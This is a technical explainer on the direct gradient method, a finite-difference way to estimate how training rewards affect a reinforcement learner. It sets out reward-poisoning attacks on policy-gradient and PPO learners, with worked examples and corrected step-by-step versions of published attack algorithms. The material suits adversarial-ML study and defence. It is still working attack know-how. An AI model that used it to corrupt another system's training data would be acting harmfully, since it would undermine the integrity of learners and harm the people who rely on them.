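# The direct gradient method: estimating by finite differences how training rewards affect a learner's performance

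## What is being differentiated, and why an attacker wants it

The direct gradient method estimates how a small change in training data alters a learner's performance after training on that data. Someone changes one number in the data slightly, reruns the learning step, and divides the resulting change in performance by the change in the number. Repeating this for every number gives a list of slopes that approximates a gradient. Yang, Wu and colleagues named the method in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (2017), while studying how to corrupt image classifiers. Sun, Huo and Huang applied it to reinforcement learning, where the numbers are rewards, in work they posted in 2020 and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021.

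Reinforcement learning trains a program, the learner, by trial and error. At each step the learner observes the state of an environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state and depends on a list of adjustable parameters, θ, usually the weights of a neural network. Rewards are the learner's only evidence about which actions are good, so anyone who can alter the rewards can alter what it learns. This is called reward poisoning. According to *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), many applications now derive rewards from human feedback or interaction data, which other people can manipulate. The paper gives training on an untrusted simulator as a practical case.

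### One batch, one update

In CartPole, a standard test problem, a cart carries an upright pole. The learner pushes the cart left or right at each step and earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. Suppose the learner plays one episode and the pole falls after 40 steps. The learner then has a batch of 40 states, 40 actions and 40 rewards. Before the learner uses the batch, an attacker with access to its memory, or to the channel that carries rewards from the environment, changes some of the rewards but not the states or actions. The learner's algorithm then computes new parameters from the current ones and the altered batch.

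Write r for the list of training rewards in the batch, r' for a changed version of that list, and f for the learner's update, so that

θ_new = f(θ, r).

Two quantities measure how good θ_new is. The learner's update tries to maximise its objective, J, which it computes from the training rewards, whether or not they have been altered. Performance, η, is the updated policy's expected total true reward, meaning the reward the environment actually gives. With unaltered training rewards, raising J tends to raise η. A poisoner wants altered rewards r' for which the learner's update raises J but lowers η.

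The rewards affect performance only through the new parameters:

r → θ_new = f(θ, r) → η(θ_new).

By the chain rule, the derivative is a product of two factors:

dη/dr = (∂η/∂θ_new) · (∂θ_new/∂r).

The factor ∂η/∂θ_new is the sensitivity of performance to the parameters. Reinforcement learning algorithms routinely estimate quantities of this kind to improve a policy. The factor ∂θ_new/∂r is harder to obtain because it requires differentiating the learner's own algorithm. It is also large. Sun, Huo and Huang used policy networks with two layers of 64 nodes, which have about 4,600 parameters for CartPole. For a batch of 40 rewards, ∂θ_new/∂r therefore has about 184,000 entries, but the attacker needs only the 40 numbers in dη/dr.

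How hard it is to compute the second factor depends on the learner. Vanilla policy gradient, the simplest learner in this family, takes a single step per batch. For each action in the batch, it computes the direction in parameter space that would make the action more probable and weights that direction by the reward the episode earned. It then averages the weighted directions and moves θ a short way along the average. The rewards enter only as weights, so θ_new is a linear function of r and its derivative is easy to write down.

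A made-up case with one parameter is small enough to work by hand. In each episode the learner makes one choice, between action A, which truly pays 1, and action B, which truly pays 0. It picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so the two actions are equally likely. The batch holds two episodes, one with each action, and r = (1, 0). With a learning rate of 1, the vanilla policy gradient update works out to

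θ_new = (r_A − r_B)/4.

With honest rewards, θ_new = 0.25, so the learner picks A with probability 0.562 and η rises from 0.5 to 0.562. Since ∂θ_new/∂r is (0.25, −0.25) and ∂η/∂θ_new is 0.562 × 0.438, or 0.246, dη/dr is about (0.062, −0.062). Raising the recorded reward for B therefore lowers performance. The direct gradient method finds the same slope for B without the formula. It adds 0.1 to the reward for B and reruns the update, which gives an η of 0.5560 instead of 0.5622, a slope of −0.062.

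Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used successor, has no such formula. It takes many gradient steps on the same batch, and θ_new is the value of the parameters after the last step. The steps aim to increase an objective that multiplies the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one by an estimate, computed from the rewards, of how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO also clips the ratio, so that an action whose probability has already moved far enough stops contributing to the gradient.

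Sun, Huo and Huang derived the second factor by hand for vanilla policy gradient and turned to the direct gradient for learners like PPO. For the i-th reward in the batch the estimate is

∂η/∂r_i ≈ [η(f(θ, r with Δ added to entry i)) − η(f(θ, r))] / Δ,

where Δ, the step size, is the small amount added before the rerun. It has nothing to do with the learner's own learning rate. The estimate treats f as a box that someone can run but need not open.

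### The attacker's problem

An attacker has to choose r' before the learner updates, knowing that the learner will then pursue its own objective on whatever rewards it finds. Sun, Huo and Huang wrote this as an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

- choose r' to make η(θ_new) as low as possible,
- where θ_new = f(θ, r'), the learner's attempt to maximise J computed from r',
- and the distance between r and r' is at most ε.

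This is the untargeted version. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a target policy and minimises the distance between it and the learner's policy after the update. For CartPole, the target was a policy that always goes right. The targeted goal is easier to evaluate because the attacker can compare the two policies directly. For the untargeted goal, the attacker has to estimate the performance of a policy that nobody has run yet, using data that the old policy collected.

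The attack power ε is the largest change allowed in one batch. For rewards, Sun, Huo and Huang measured the change as the Euclidean distance between r and r' divided by the square root of the number of rewards, which is the root-mean-square change per reward. In the 40-step CartPole batch, a power of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every reward by 0.1, or shift only one by about 0.63. A separate limit, the attack budget, is the number of batches the attacker may change over the whole of training. In the two-action case, a power of 0.5 is enough to stop the learning. The gradient has equal and opposite entries, so the attacker subtracts 0.5 from the reward for A and adds 0.5 to the reward for B. The learner then receives equal rewards for both actions, and θ stays at 0.

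Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues instead measure an attack by the total absolute change it makes to rewards over all episodes. For linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features, they determine when an attacker can hold a learner to a target policy in nearly all episodes while this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The attacker needs a reward function of the same linear form that leaves the rewards of the target actions unchanged but makes each target action better than every alternative, by some fixed margin, in every state the target policy visits. If such a function exists, the attacker changes rewards only when the learner strays from the target, which a competent learner does less and less. Otherwise, the total change needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against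 a standard learner with no defences. From a large dη/dr on one batch, an attacker can therefore tell which way to change the rewards, but not whether the total change would stay small over a whole training run.

Sun, Huo and Huang pose the attacker's problem as solving for one update at a time, ignoring later losses. An attacker who cares about the end of training would ideally choose all the changes jointly, but later batches do not exist yet and will depend on the policy that the current change produces. They show that, for deterministic environments and policies, the resulting sequence of changes always respects the limits on the attack, and they acknowledge that it may not be the best one.

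Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks on learners that receive one data point at a time. They write the update in the same form, with new parameters as a function f of old parameters and data, but their attacker minimises a discounted sum of costs over all future updates. One of their algorithms draws plausible future data from what has already arrived, plans several changes ahead, makes only the first, and then plans again. In their experiments, this kind of planning clearly beat a greedy heuristic borrowed from earlier work, which is some reason to expect that one-update attacks do less damage than they could. Planning is easier in their setting, though, because the data come from a fixed distribution whatever the attacker does, while in reinforcement learning a changed policy goes on to collect different data.

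To rerun f, the attacker must also have f. Sun, Huo and Huang describe two attackers, both of which see the batches but don't know how the environment works. The white-box attacker also knows the learner's algorithm and current parameters, so it can copy the parameters and compute the learner's next update exactly, apart from any randomness in the algorithm. The black-box attacker doesn't see the parameters, so it trains its own policy with the learner's algorithm on the data the learner receives, and uses that policy as a stand-in. Both attackers predict the learner's next policy by simulating its update.

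Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. For Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, a white-box attacker also knows the environment. Sun, Huo and Huang's black-box attacker still knows which algorithm the learner runs, but other papers often use the term more strictly. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker starts with no knowledge of the learner or environment and observes only the learner's actions. The attacker in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* also knows neither the algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. Neither attacker could use the direct gradient method as it stands, because neither has the learner's update to rerun. *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* gets around the same obstacle by assuming that any efficient learner will mostly take optimal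 or nearly optimal actions during training.

A reward designer who wants the learner to improve faster needs the same derivative, dη/dr, as an attacker, but changes the rewards in the opposite direction, to increase η. Zhang and colleagues treat poisoning as the same kind of control problem as online teaching, a parallel line of research in which a teacher picks the sequence of training examples that speeds up learning.

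### Where the name comes from

Yang and colleagues attacked classifiers that keep retraining on incoming data. Their attacker knows the network's structure and exact weights, and can insert an image with a false label, for instance a handwritten 5 labelled as a 6. The network takes one gradient step on this poisoned image. The attacker then measures the updated network's loss on a group of normal images, typically 100, and wants to know how to change each pixel of the poisoned image to increase that loss.

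The chain rule again gives a product of two factors. The first is the sensitivity of the loss to the updated weights, which ordinary backpropagation supplies. The second is the sensitivity of the updated weights to the pixels. Because the weights moved along a gradient, this second factor is a derivative of a derivative, measuring how the gradient with respect to the weights changes as a pixel changes. Yang and colleagues judged it difficult to calculate, either from an explicit formula or by anything resembling backpropagation. Instead, they added a small amount to one pixel, recomputed the loss, and divided the change in loss by the amount added. The gradient is called "direct" because this calculation follows the definition of a derivative, without the chain rule. They described the idea as traditional and used it mainly as a baseline for their own faster method, since the calculation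 must be repeated for each pixel and even an image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784.

Sun, Huo and Huang cite Yang and colleagues for the method, but change rewards instead of pixels. Yang and colleagues try to raise the loss on normal images, while an untargeted attacker on a reinforcement learner tries to lower its performance η. Both papers measure the loss or performance after one update. That update is one gradient step on one image for Yang and colleagues, and one pass of the learner's algorithm over one batch for Sun, Huo and Huang, which for PPO contains many gradient steps. Their vanilla policy gradient and PPO learners trained for 1,000 episodes and updated after each one, so a training curve reflects up to 1,000 separately computed changes to the rewards, each aimed only at the next policy.

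## Which learner updates have a derivative

The direct gradient method needs no formula for the learner's update, f, but the slope it returns approximates dη/dr only where that derivative exists. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, assume that the new parameters have a derivative with respect to the rewards. Whether this derivative exists depends on how f turns rewards into parameters. A learner can take one gradient step per batch, go straight to the best parameters for the batch, or, like PPO, take many small steps towards them.

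### One gradient step

Let g_t be the gradient of log π(a_t | s_t) with respect to θ, the direction that makes the action at step t more probable. In its simplest version, vanilla policy gradient weights every g_t in an episode by the episode's total reward. A common refinement leaves out rewards that came before the action, which the action cannot have caused, and discounts later ones by a factor γ per step:

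G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With learning rate α and N episodes in the batch, the update is

θ_new = θ + (α/N) · (sum of G_t g_t over all steps of all episodes).

The reward r_t enters G_t with weight 1, G_{t−1} with weight γ, G_{t−2} with weight γ², and so on back to the start of the episode. Collecting these terms gives the derivative:

∂θ_new/∂r_t = (α/N) · (g_t + γ g_{t−1} + γ² g_{t−2} + … + γ^{t−1} g_1).

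In a three-step episode with γ = 0.99, changing the first reward moves the parameters along g_1 only, while changing the third moves them along g_3 + 0.99 g_2 + 0.98 g_1. The derivative doesn't depend on the rewards, so it is the same for an honest batch and a poisoned one.

Sun and colleagues give the same sum without the factor α/N. This omission does little harm because their learner updated after every episode, so N was 1, and leaving out α rescales all the slopes equally without changing the direction of the attack. A more important problem is that the derivative doesn't match the update rule they state just before it. That rule uses the undiscounted total reward, so every reward in an episode multiplies every g_t in it, and the derivative would be (α/N) · (g_1 + … + g_T) for each of the episode's T rewards. An attacker with a single 40-step CartPole episode would find 40 equal slopes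 and so would shift all 40 rewards by the same amount. Under the discounted rule the slopes differ, so the attacker can make larger changes to the rewards that have more effect.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) had already worked out this derivative, including the learning rate, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, where they used it to help a learner. They use a neural network to add a bonus to the environment's reward, and adjust the network so that the learner's next update raises the true reward. If each reward is treated as a separate parameter, their formula becomes the one above. With the bonus, A2C, a policy gradient learner that also estimates how good each state is, did better on all 15 Atari games they tried, although they report the best of several settings for each game. PPO did better on four of five simulated robots whose rewards arrived with a delay.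 The derivation covers a single gradient step, so the PPO result shows that a one-step derivative can be useful for PPO, but doesn't provide a derivative of PPO's whole update.

The formula depends on g_t, which exists only for learners that adjust action probabilities by gradient steps. For other learners, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) replaces the actual learner with a simplified one whose update has a usable derivative. The resulting rule needs only samples of the actual policy's behaviour.

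The two-action case from the previous section is the smallest example of all this. From here on, actions A and B are actions 1 and 2, their recorded rewards are r1 and r2, and the learning rate is 4 instead of 1. The true rewards are still 1 and 0. Starting from θ = 0 with one sample of each action, the vanilla policy gradient update gives θ_new = r1 − r2, so the updated probability of action 1 is

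p = σ(r1 − r2),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Performance η equals p, which is 0.7311 with honest rewards. Its slope is p(1 − p) = 0.1966 in r1 and −0.1966 in r2.

### An exact maximum

Now suppose the learner finds the parameters that maximise its objective J for the given rewards. Such an update has no steps to differentiate, yet it often has a derivative. At the top of a smooth peak, the slope of J in θ is zero. A small change in one reward tilts J, so the slope at the old peak is no longer zero and the peak moves to wherever it is. A sharply curved peak barely moves, while a broad one moves a long way for the same tilt. The implicit function theorem gives the exact amount:

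dθ_new/dr = −(∂²J/∂θ²)^(−1) · ∂²J/∂θ∂r,

with both second derivatives taken at the peak. The second factor is the tilt, and the inverse divides it by the curvature.

Gould, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization*, prove the formula for both minima and maxima. It requires J to have second derivatives and the curvature matrix ∂²J/∂θ² to have an inverse. *Amortized Implicit Differentiation for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2021) guarantees an inverse and a unique optimum by assuming that the inner objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Neural networks rarely satisfy that assumption. The matrix is also large, with about 21 million entries for the CartPole policy of about 4,600 parameters. Gould and colleagues point out,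 though, that the same inverse can be used for every input, so an attacker would not have to recompute it for each reward.

The two-action p also comes out of an exact maximum. Let the learner choose p to maximise

p·r1 + (1 − p)·r2 + H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The last term is the entropy of the choice. It is largest when the two actions are equally likely, so it gives the learner a reason to keep trying both. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = r1 − r2, which is p = σ(r1 − r2) again. The second derivative at the peak is −1/(p(1 − p)), and raising r1 changes the first derivative at a rate of 1. The theorem therefore gives the derivative of p with respect to r1 as p(1 − p), or 0.1966, without differentiating σ.

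Without the entropy term, the objective is linear in p and its maximum lies at one end, so this greedy learner sets p = 1 if r1 exceeds r2 and p = 0 otherwise. The objective has no curvature to divide by, so the theorem does not apply. At r = (1, 0), performance has zero slope in either reward. It stays at 1 until r1 falls to r2, where it jumps to 0. *Learning Randomly Perturbed Structured Predictors for Direct Loss Minimization* (Cohen Indelman and Hazan, 2021) describes the same problem for predictors that pick the highest-scoring of many discrete options. The choice is piecewise constant in the parameters that determine the scores, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

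The greedy learner is vulnerable even though its slope is zero. An attack of power 0.5 that sets both rewards to 0.5 cuts its performance from 1 to 0. The same attack cuts the smooth learner's performance from 0.73 to 0.5. An attacker who relied on the gradient would target the smooth learner, even though the greedy learner is more fragile.

Adding suitable random noise to the rewards makes the greedy learner match the other learner on average. Cohen Indelman and Hazan add random numbers to the scores before picking the best option, and prove that ties then have probability zero. If the noise on each of the two rewards is independent and follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side, the greedy learner picks action 1 with probability exactly σ(r1 − r2). Its performance averaged over the noise therefore has a slope of 0.1966, although the slope in almost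 every single run is still 0. Estimating the average slope from single runs is noisy because the estimate depends on occasional jumps in performance.

Jumps can also occur when J is smooth but has more than one peak. An example is J = −(θ² − 1)² + rθ, where θ is a single parameter and r is a single reward. For r near 0, J has one peak near θ = −1 and another near θ = 1. The theorem applies to both, and each moves with a slope of about 1/8. The peaks are equally high at r = 0. As r passes from just below 0 to just above, the highest point switches from the left peak to the right one, and θ_new jumps by 2. Gould and colleagues warn about this kind of switch. Their formula holds at every stationary point, but someone using it has to make sure that successive solutions follow the same stationary point.

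### PPO

Sun and colleagues use the direct gradient for PPO because, they write, its update rule is "an argmax function", meaning that it returns the parameters that maximise the objective. This is a weak reason, because an argmax can have a derivative. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, identifies that derivative as the one problematic term in nested problems like the attacker's, but the implicit function theorem supplies it wherever the peak is unique and curved. PPO's update is also not an argmax, since Sun and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that the update rule f only approximates the maximiser and need not reach it.

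In practice, PPO runs a set number of optimiser steps, which *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as an inner optimisation loop. The version Zheng and colleagues used collects 2,048 steps of experience and goes through them 10 times in groups of 32, which takes 640 optimiser steps. By default, RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library, goes through 4,000 steps of experience 30 times in groups of 128, which takes more than 900 optimiser steps.

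Each of these steps is simple enough to differentiate. If step k is a plain gradient step, θ_{k+1} = θ_k + α ∂J/∂θ, then

dθ_{k+1}/dr = dθ_k/dr + α · (∂²J/∂θ² · dθ_k/dr + ∂²J/∂θ∂r).

The last term is the direct effect of the rewards on the step. The term before it arises because the rewards have already moved θ_k, which changes the gradient. Applying this rule several hundred times gives the derivative of the whole update, so that derivative exists if each step has one, but it has no short formula.

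PPO's clipping complicates the individual steps. For one sample, let w be the probability ratio that PPO clips, Â the action's estimated advantage (how much better than expected it turned out) and c the clip range, often 0.2. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the objective

min(w·Â, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c)·Â),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. *KLip-PPO* (2026) works out the gradient case by case. Inside the range, the sample contributes Â times the gradient of w. If a good action's ratio has risen above 1 + c, or a bad action's ratio has fallen below 1 − c, the sample contributes nothing. If the ratio has left the range in the wrong direction, with a good action now less probable than 1 − c allows or a bad one more probable than 1 + c allows, the sample contributes in full. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)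 describes the gradient as zero outside the range, which overlooks this last case, but it rightly calls the gradient discontinuous.

The two-action case shows how the discontinuity affects f. Each action's advantage is its reward minus the batch average, so honest rewards give advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. With c = 0.2, both samples reach their limits at p = 0.6. The objective is flat beyond that point, so "the argmax" does not identify a single policy, and the learner's final policy depends on the steps it takes. With a learning rate of 0.5, plain gradient ascent moves p from 0.5 to 0.531, 0.562, 0.592 and 0.621, then stops because the gradient there is zero.

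As r1 rises from 1, the final p rises with an initial slope of 0.113. But when r1 reaches about 1.09, the third step just reaches 0.6, so the learner doesn't take the fourth, and the final p drops from 0.631 to 0.600. A forward difference with Δ = 0.1 spans this drop and gives −0.20, which has the wrong sign.

A kink in the objective therefore causes a jump in the updated parameters. Jumps in a realistic batch are much smaller, because samples usually cross their limits one at a time. For a plain gradient step with Zheng and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0003 and groups of 32, a single crossing shifts the parameters by about 0.00001 times that sample's gradient. But there may be many crossings, and later steps can amplify or damp the shifts. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves that the clipped and unclipped gradients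 agree except for samples at or beyond their limits. On the first step every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and PPO takes an ordinary policy gradient step.

Other parts of PPO produce kinks in f itself, where θ_new is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. The implementation used by Zheng and colleagues shortens any gradient longer than 0.5 to 0.5, so f has a kink wherever a change in rewards pushes the length past that limit. The rectified linear units in their Atari networks also have a kink at zero, so the gradient of the network can jump, as it does with clipping. Sun and colleagues used tanh units, which are smooth.

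Early stopping produces larger jumps. In the implementation that accompanies OpenAI's guide *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the learner stops taking steps once the new policy's average divergence from the old one passes a threshold. A tiny change in one reward can make the learner stop one step earlier or later, which changes θ_new by a whole optimiser step. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) replaces clipping with a stopping rule, and this variant outperformed PPO on many continuous control tasks in the paper's experiments. Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, replaces the hard clip with a smooth curve, which removes the jumps the hard clip causes.

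If the random shuffling of the batch is held fixed, PPO's update is smooth between these thresholds, so the derivative assumed by Sun and colleagues exists for almost every list of rewards. But it describes the update only between one threshold and the next, and adding Δ may cross a threshold.

### How hard the second derivative is to compute

Yang and colleagues avoided the chain rule for a different reason. It needs a second derivative, which they thought neither a formula nor backpropagation could readily supply. For one gradient step on a poisoned image x, the new weights change with the pixels at the rate −α ∂²L/∂w∂x, where L is the loss on the poisoned image and w the weights before the step. They argued that this derivative is hard to compute because the first derivatives with respect to w and x are complicated functions of each other.

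They were right about the formula. Backpropagation, however, needs no formula for the whole network. It is a case of automatic differentiation, in which software records each elementary operation of a calculation and applies the chain rule to the operations one by one. Computing a gradient is itself a calculation made of such operations, so the software can differentiate it again. The attacker proceeds as follows:

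- backpropagate the poisoned image's loss to get ∂L/∂w, recording the operations;
- take the gradient step, then backpropagate the loss on the normal images to get its gradient v with respect to the new weights;
- hold v fixed, form the single number v · ∂L/∂w, and backpropagate that number to the pixels;
- multiply the result by −α.

Repeated differentiation gives the slope for every pixel at once, without building the full matrix of second derivatives. It takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one ordinary gradient, however many pixels the image has, whereas the direct gradient method needs an extra update for each pixel. Common deep learning libraries now routinely support it. Yang and colleagues worked in MXNet, an early library, and their judgement may partly reflect the tools they had in 2017.

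Rewards are easier to handle than pixels because, in a policy gradient step, each reward only multiplies a gradient that does not depend on it. The mixed derivative in the closed form above therefore contains only the first derivatives g_t. Second derivatives of the network enter with the second optimiser step, through the term ∂²J/∂θ² · dθ_k/dr. Automatic differentiation can compute that term too. Carrying it through all of PPO's steps is called unrolled differentiation, and the main difficulties are memory and computing time. At a kink or a jump, automatic differentiation returns the slope of the branch the calculation took. In the two-action PPO case that slope is 0.113, which does not reflect the drop at 1.09.

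## The procedure, one reward at a time

The direct gradient method replaces this differentiation with repeated runs of the learner's update. With e_i standing for a list that has 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, the estimate of the i-th slope is

∂η/∂r_i ≈ [η(f(θ, r + Δ·e_i)) − η(f(θ, r))] / Δ.

The second term in the brackets is the baseline, the performance after an update on the unchanged rewards. It is the same for every i, so the attacker computes it once and then runs one perturbed update for each reward. Every run must start from the same θ, but the update overwrites the parameters, so the attacker saves a copy first and restores it before each run. The copy must also include everything else the update changes, such as the optimiser's running averages and, for PPO, the second network that estimates how good each state is.

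In the two-action case at r = (1, 0), the learner's update gives θ_new = r1 − r2 and performance is σ(θ_new). With Δ = 0.1, the direct gradient takes three updates:

| Rewards | θ_new | Performance | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.7311 | baseline |
| (1.1, 0) | 1.1 | 0.7503 | 0.1920 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.7109 | −0.2011 |

The exact slopes are 0.1966 and −0.1966, so each estimate is off by about 2%. The errors arise because σ flattens as θ_new rises. Adding 0.1 to r1 moves the learner to a flatter part of the curve, which makes the first estimate too small, while adding 0.1 to r2 moves it to a steeper part, which makes the second too large in magnitude.

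Sun and colleagues print the formula with r + Δ in place of r + Δ·e_i. Read literally, their version adds Δ to every reward at once, so it produces a single number instead of a gradient with one entry per reward. In the two-action case that number is 0, because the learner responds only to the difference between the two rewards, and (1.1, 0.1) has the same difference as (1, 0).

### The image version

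Algorithm 1 in the paper by Yang and colleagues wraps this estimate in a loop that gradually reshapes a poisoned image:

1. Train the network on normal data to obtain the original weights, w_o. Choose a starting image and give it a false label.
2. Update the original network on the current poisoned image, which gives new weights, w_p.
3. Run the normal images through the updated network and add up their losses. This total is the baseline.
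4. For each pixel of the poisoned image, add a small amount Δx, update the network on the altered image, measure the total loss again, and divide the change in loss by Δx.
5. Add a fixed amount α to every pixel with a positive slope and subtract α from every pixel with a negative slope.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the loss has changed by less than a chosen threshold since the previous round.

Because step 2 always returns to w_o, the changes build up only in the image. After the last round, the attacker has one image, designed to do as much harm as possible in a single update of the original network.

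As printed, step 4 injects the altered image into w_p, the network that has already learned from the poisoned image. A derivative compares two versions of the same update, so both have to start from w_o. Starting from w_p trains the network on the whole image a second time, on top of the effect of changing one pixel. Subtracting the baseline from step 3 doesn't remove the effect of this second round of training, and dividing by a small Δx magnifies it, so every pixel's slope includes the same large error.

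The two-action case shows how much damage this does. If the learner's probability of action 1 before an update is p, the vanilla policy gradient update on one sample of each action is

θ_new = θ + 2·[(1 − p)·r1 − p·r2],

which reduces to r1 − r2 when θ = 0. The baseline update takes θ from 0 to 1. Rerunning the update from θ = 1 instead of θ = 0, with 0.1 added to each reward in turn, gives performances of 0.8309 and 0.8009. Subtracting the baseline of 0.7311 and dividing by 0.1 gives slopes of 1.00 and 0.70. Both are positive, although raising r2 really lowers performance. An attacker who followed these slopes would lower both rewards, and lowering r2 would help the learner.

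A more charitable reading is that both losses in the difference come from updates that start at w_p. Both then include a second update, whose shared effect cancels. In the two-action case, the slopes are 0.077 and −0.223. They have the right signs but describe a second update on the same data, not the first.

The images in the paper suggest that the experiments did not use the faulty version. In that version, a second poisoned update would normally raise the loss on normal images, so almost every slope would be positive and step 5 would brighten almost every pixel by the same amount. But when Yang and colleagues started from random noise labeled 6, it turned into a fuzzy shape close to a 6, which adding the same amount to every pixel could not have produced. Anyone reimplementing the algorithm should restore w_o before each perturbed update.

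The stopping test also needs a small correction. Step 6 advances the round counter before comparing the current and previous rounds' losses, so the current round's loss has not been measured yet. It makes sense to compare the last two losses measured in step 3 instead, which requires at least two rounds. The derivation uses α for both the network's learning rate and the factor that multiplies the image gradient, though the two need not be equal.

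### Using only the sign

Step 5 adds α times the sign of the gradient, so it discards the size of each slope. In the derivation that leads up to the algorithm, Yang and colleagues instead add α times the gradient itself. They mention α = 0.1 as an example and allow α to vary during the attack. They do not give a value for Δx.

Whether the sign is a good choice depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Suppose two inputs have slopes of 0.4 and 0.1. If each input may change by at most 1, the attacker should change both by the full amount, as the sign rule does, for a predicted gain of 0.5. If the Euclidean length of the change may be at most 1, the best direction is the gradient, with a predicted gain of 0.41. Changing both inputs equally, with the same Euclidean length, would have a predicted gain of only 0.35, because it changes the weaker input too much and the stronger one too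 little.

Under the sign rule, an error in the size of a slope doesn't change the move as long as the sign is right, so 0.1920 and 0.1966 lead to the same move. When a slope is close to zero, however, a small error can reverse the sign and move the pixel by the full α in the wrong direction. A fixed α can also keep the loop from settling, because a pixel near its best value may jump back and forth across it. The threshold in step 6 has to be large enough to stop the loop despite these jumps.

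Algorithm 1 has no projection step to bring the data back within a limit, because Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker may insert any image. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, ten moves of 0.1 in the same direction cover the whole range, so an implementation would have to clip the result to keep the image valid.

### The reward version

A reward poisoner works on a batch that the learner has already collected and has to stay within the attack power. Algorithm 3 in the paper by Sun and colleagues therefore uses projected gradient descent, which alternates a step along the gradient with a return to the allowed region. With the printed errors corrected, the work on one batch goes as follows:

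1. Set r' equal to the honest rewards r, run the imitated update (the attacker's own rerun of the learner's update), and estimate the resulting performance.
2. For each i, restore the saved parameters, run the update on r' + Δ·e_i, and estimate performance again.
3. Subtract the baseline from each result and divide by Δ, which gives the direct gradient at r'.
4. Subtract the gradient, multiplied by a rate the attacker chooses, from r'.
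5. If r' is now too far from r, shrink the whole change until it is within the limit.
6. Run the update on the new r' to get a new baseline, and either stop or go back to step 2.

When an attack has a target policy, every step uses the distance between the learner's new policy and the target instead of the learner's performance. Without a target, the attacker must estimate performance from old data, which adds further errors.

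The attacker changes a reward by the step size Δ to measure a slope. The rate in step 4 is a separate parameter that controls how far the attacker then moves the rewards based on the measured slopes.

The limit in step 5 depends on the length of the batch. Because the attack power ε limits the root-mean-square change per reward, a batch of n rewards allows a Euclidean distance of ε√n. If the change has length ‖r' − r‖ and this exceeds ε√n, the projection is

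r' ← r + (r' − r) · ε√n / ‖r' − r‖.

With a power of 0.1, the allowed distance is 0.63 for 40 rewards and 0.89 for 80, so the attacker has to recalculate it whenever the number of rewards in the batch changes. When projecting, the attacker also has to measure the distance from the honest rewards, not from the previous r'. Otherwise each round could move the rewards by the full allowed distance again, and ten rounds could move them ten times that far.

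In the two-action case, let the allowed Euclidean distance be 0.2, which corresponds to a power of 0.2/√2, or 0.141. With a rate of 1, the attacker subtracts the direct gradient (0.1920, −0.2011) from (1, 0) and gets (0.8080, 0.2011). The change has length

√(0.1920² + 0.2011²) = 0.2780,

which is too long. Multiplying it by 0.2/0.2780, or 0.719, shortens it to (−0.1381, 0.1446). The poisoned rewards are therefore (0.8619, 0.1446). They differ by 0.7172, and σ(0.7172) = 0.6720, so one round lowers performance from 0.7311 to 0.6720.

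The errors in the slopes barely matter here. With the exact gradient, the attacker would move the two rewards by equal amounts in opposite directions and reach a performance of 0.67198, the lowest possible within the limit. The direct gradient reaches 0.67200. The projection fixes the length of the change, so only an error in its direction can weaken the attack. Having one slope 2% too steep and the other 2% too shallow turns that direction by just over one degree.

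A second round changes almost nothing. The slopes at the new rewards are about 0.217 and −0.224, and after another step and projection the rewards become (0.8614, 0.1442), which lowers performance by less than 0.00001. A threshold like the one in Algorithm 1 would stop the loop here. With a rate of 0.1 instead of 1, each step covers only about 0.03, and the attacker needs seven rounds to reach the limit instead of one.

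### Corrections to the printed reward algorithm

Algorithm 3 has a few notation errors, some of which would break the attack if a programmer copied them. The most serious is in line 18, which reruns the update after the rewards have changed. This line should evaluate the poisoned rewards, which Sun and colleagues write as ř, but it evaluates r', which appears to be a working copy used for the perturbed updates.

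If that working copy still held the last perturbation, it would equal (1, 0.1) in the two-action case, and line 18 would give a performance of 0.7109 instead of 0.6720. If the attacker then used 0.7109 as the baseline for a second round, the estimated slopes would be −0.173 and −0.614 instead of about 0.217 and −0.224. The first slope would have the wrong sign, so the attacker would raise r1 and undo part of the attack.

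Line 11 uses a performance η_c that no other line defines. It is presumably the baseline for the current rewards, which the difference requires.

The algorithm also has a subroutine, Update(), that takes a list of rewards, r. The learner's update should use the poisoned rewards, but the estimate of η has to use the true ones. A programmer who used one list for both would measure how much poisoned reward the new policy earns. In the two-action case, that quantity has slopes of 0.942 and 0.088 at the honest rewards, so the attacker would lower r2 as well as r1, and a projected step of length 0.2 would reduce performance only to 0.694.

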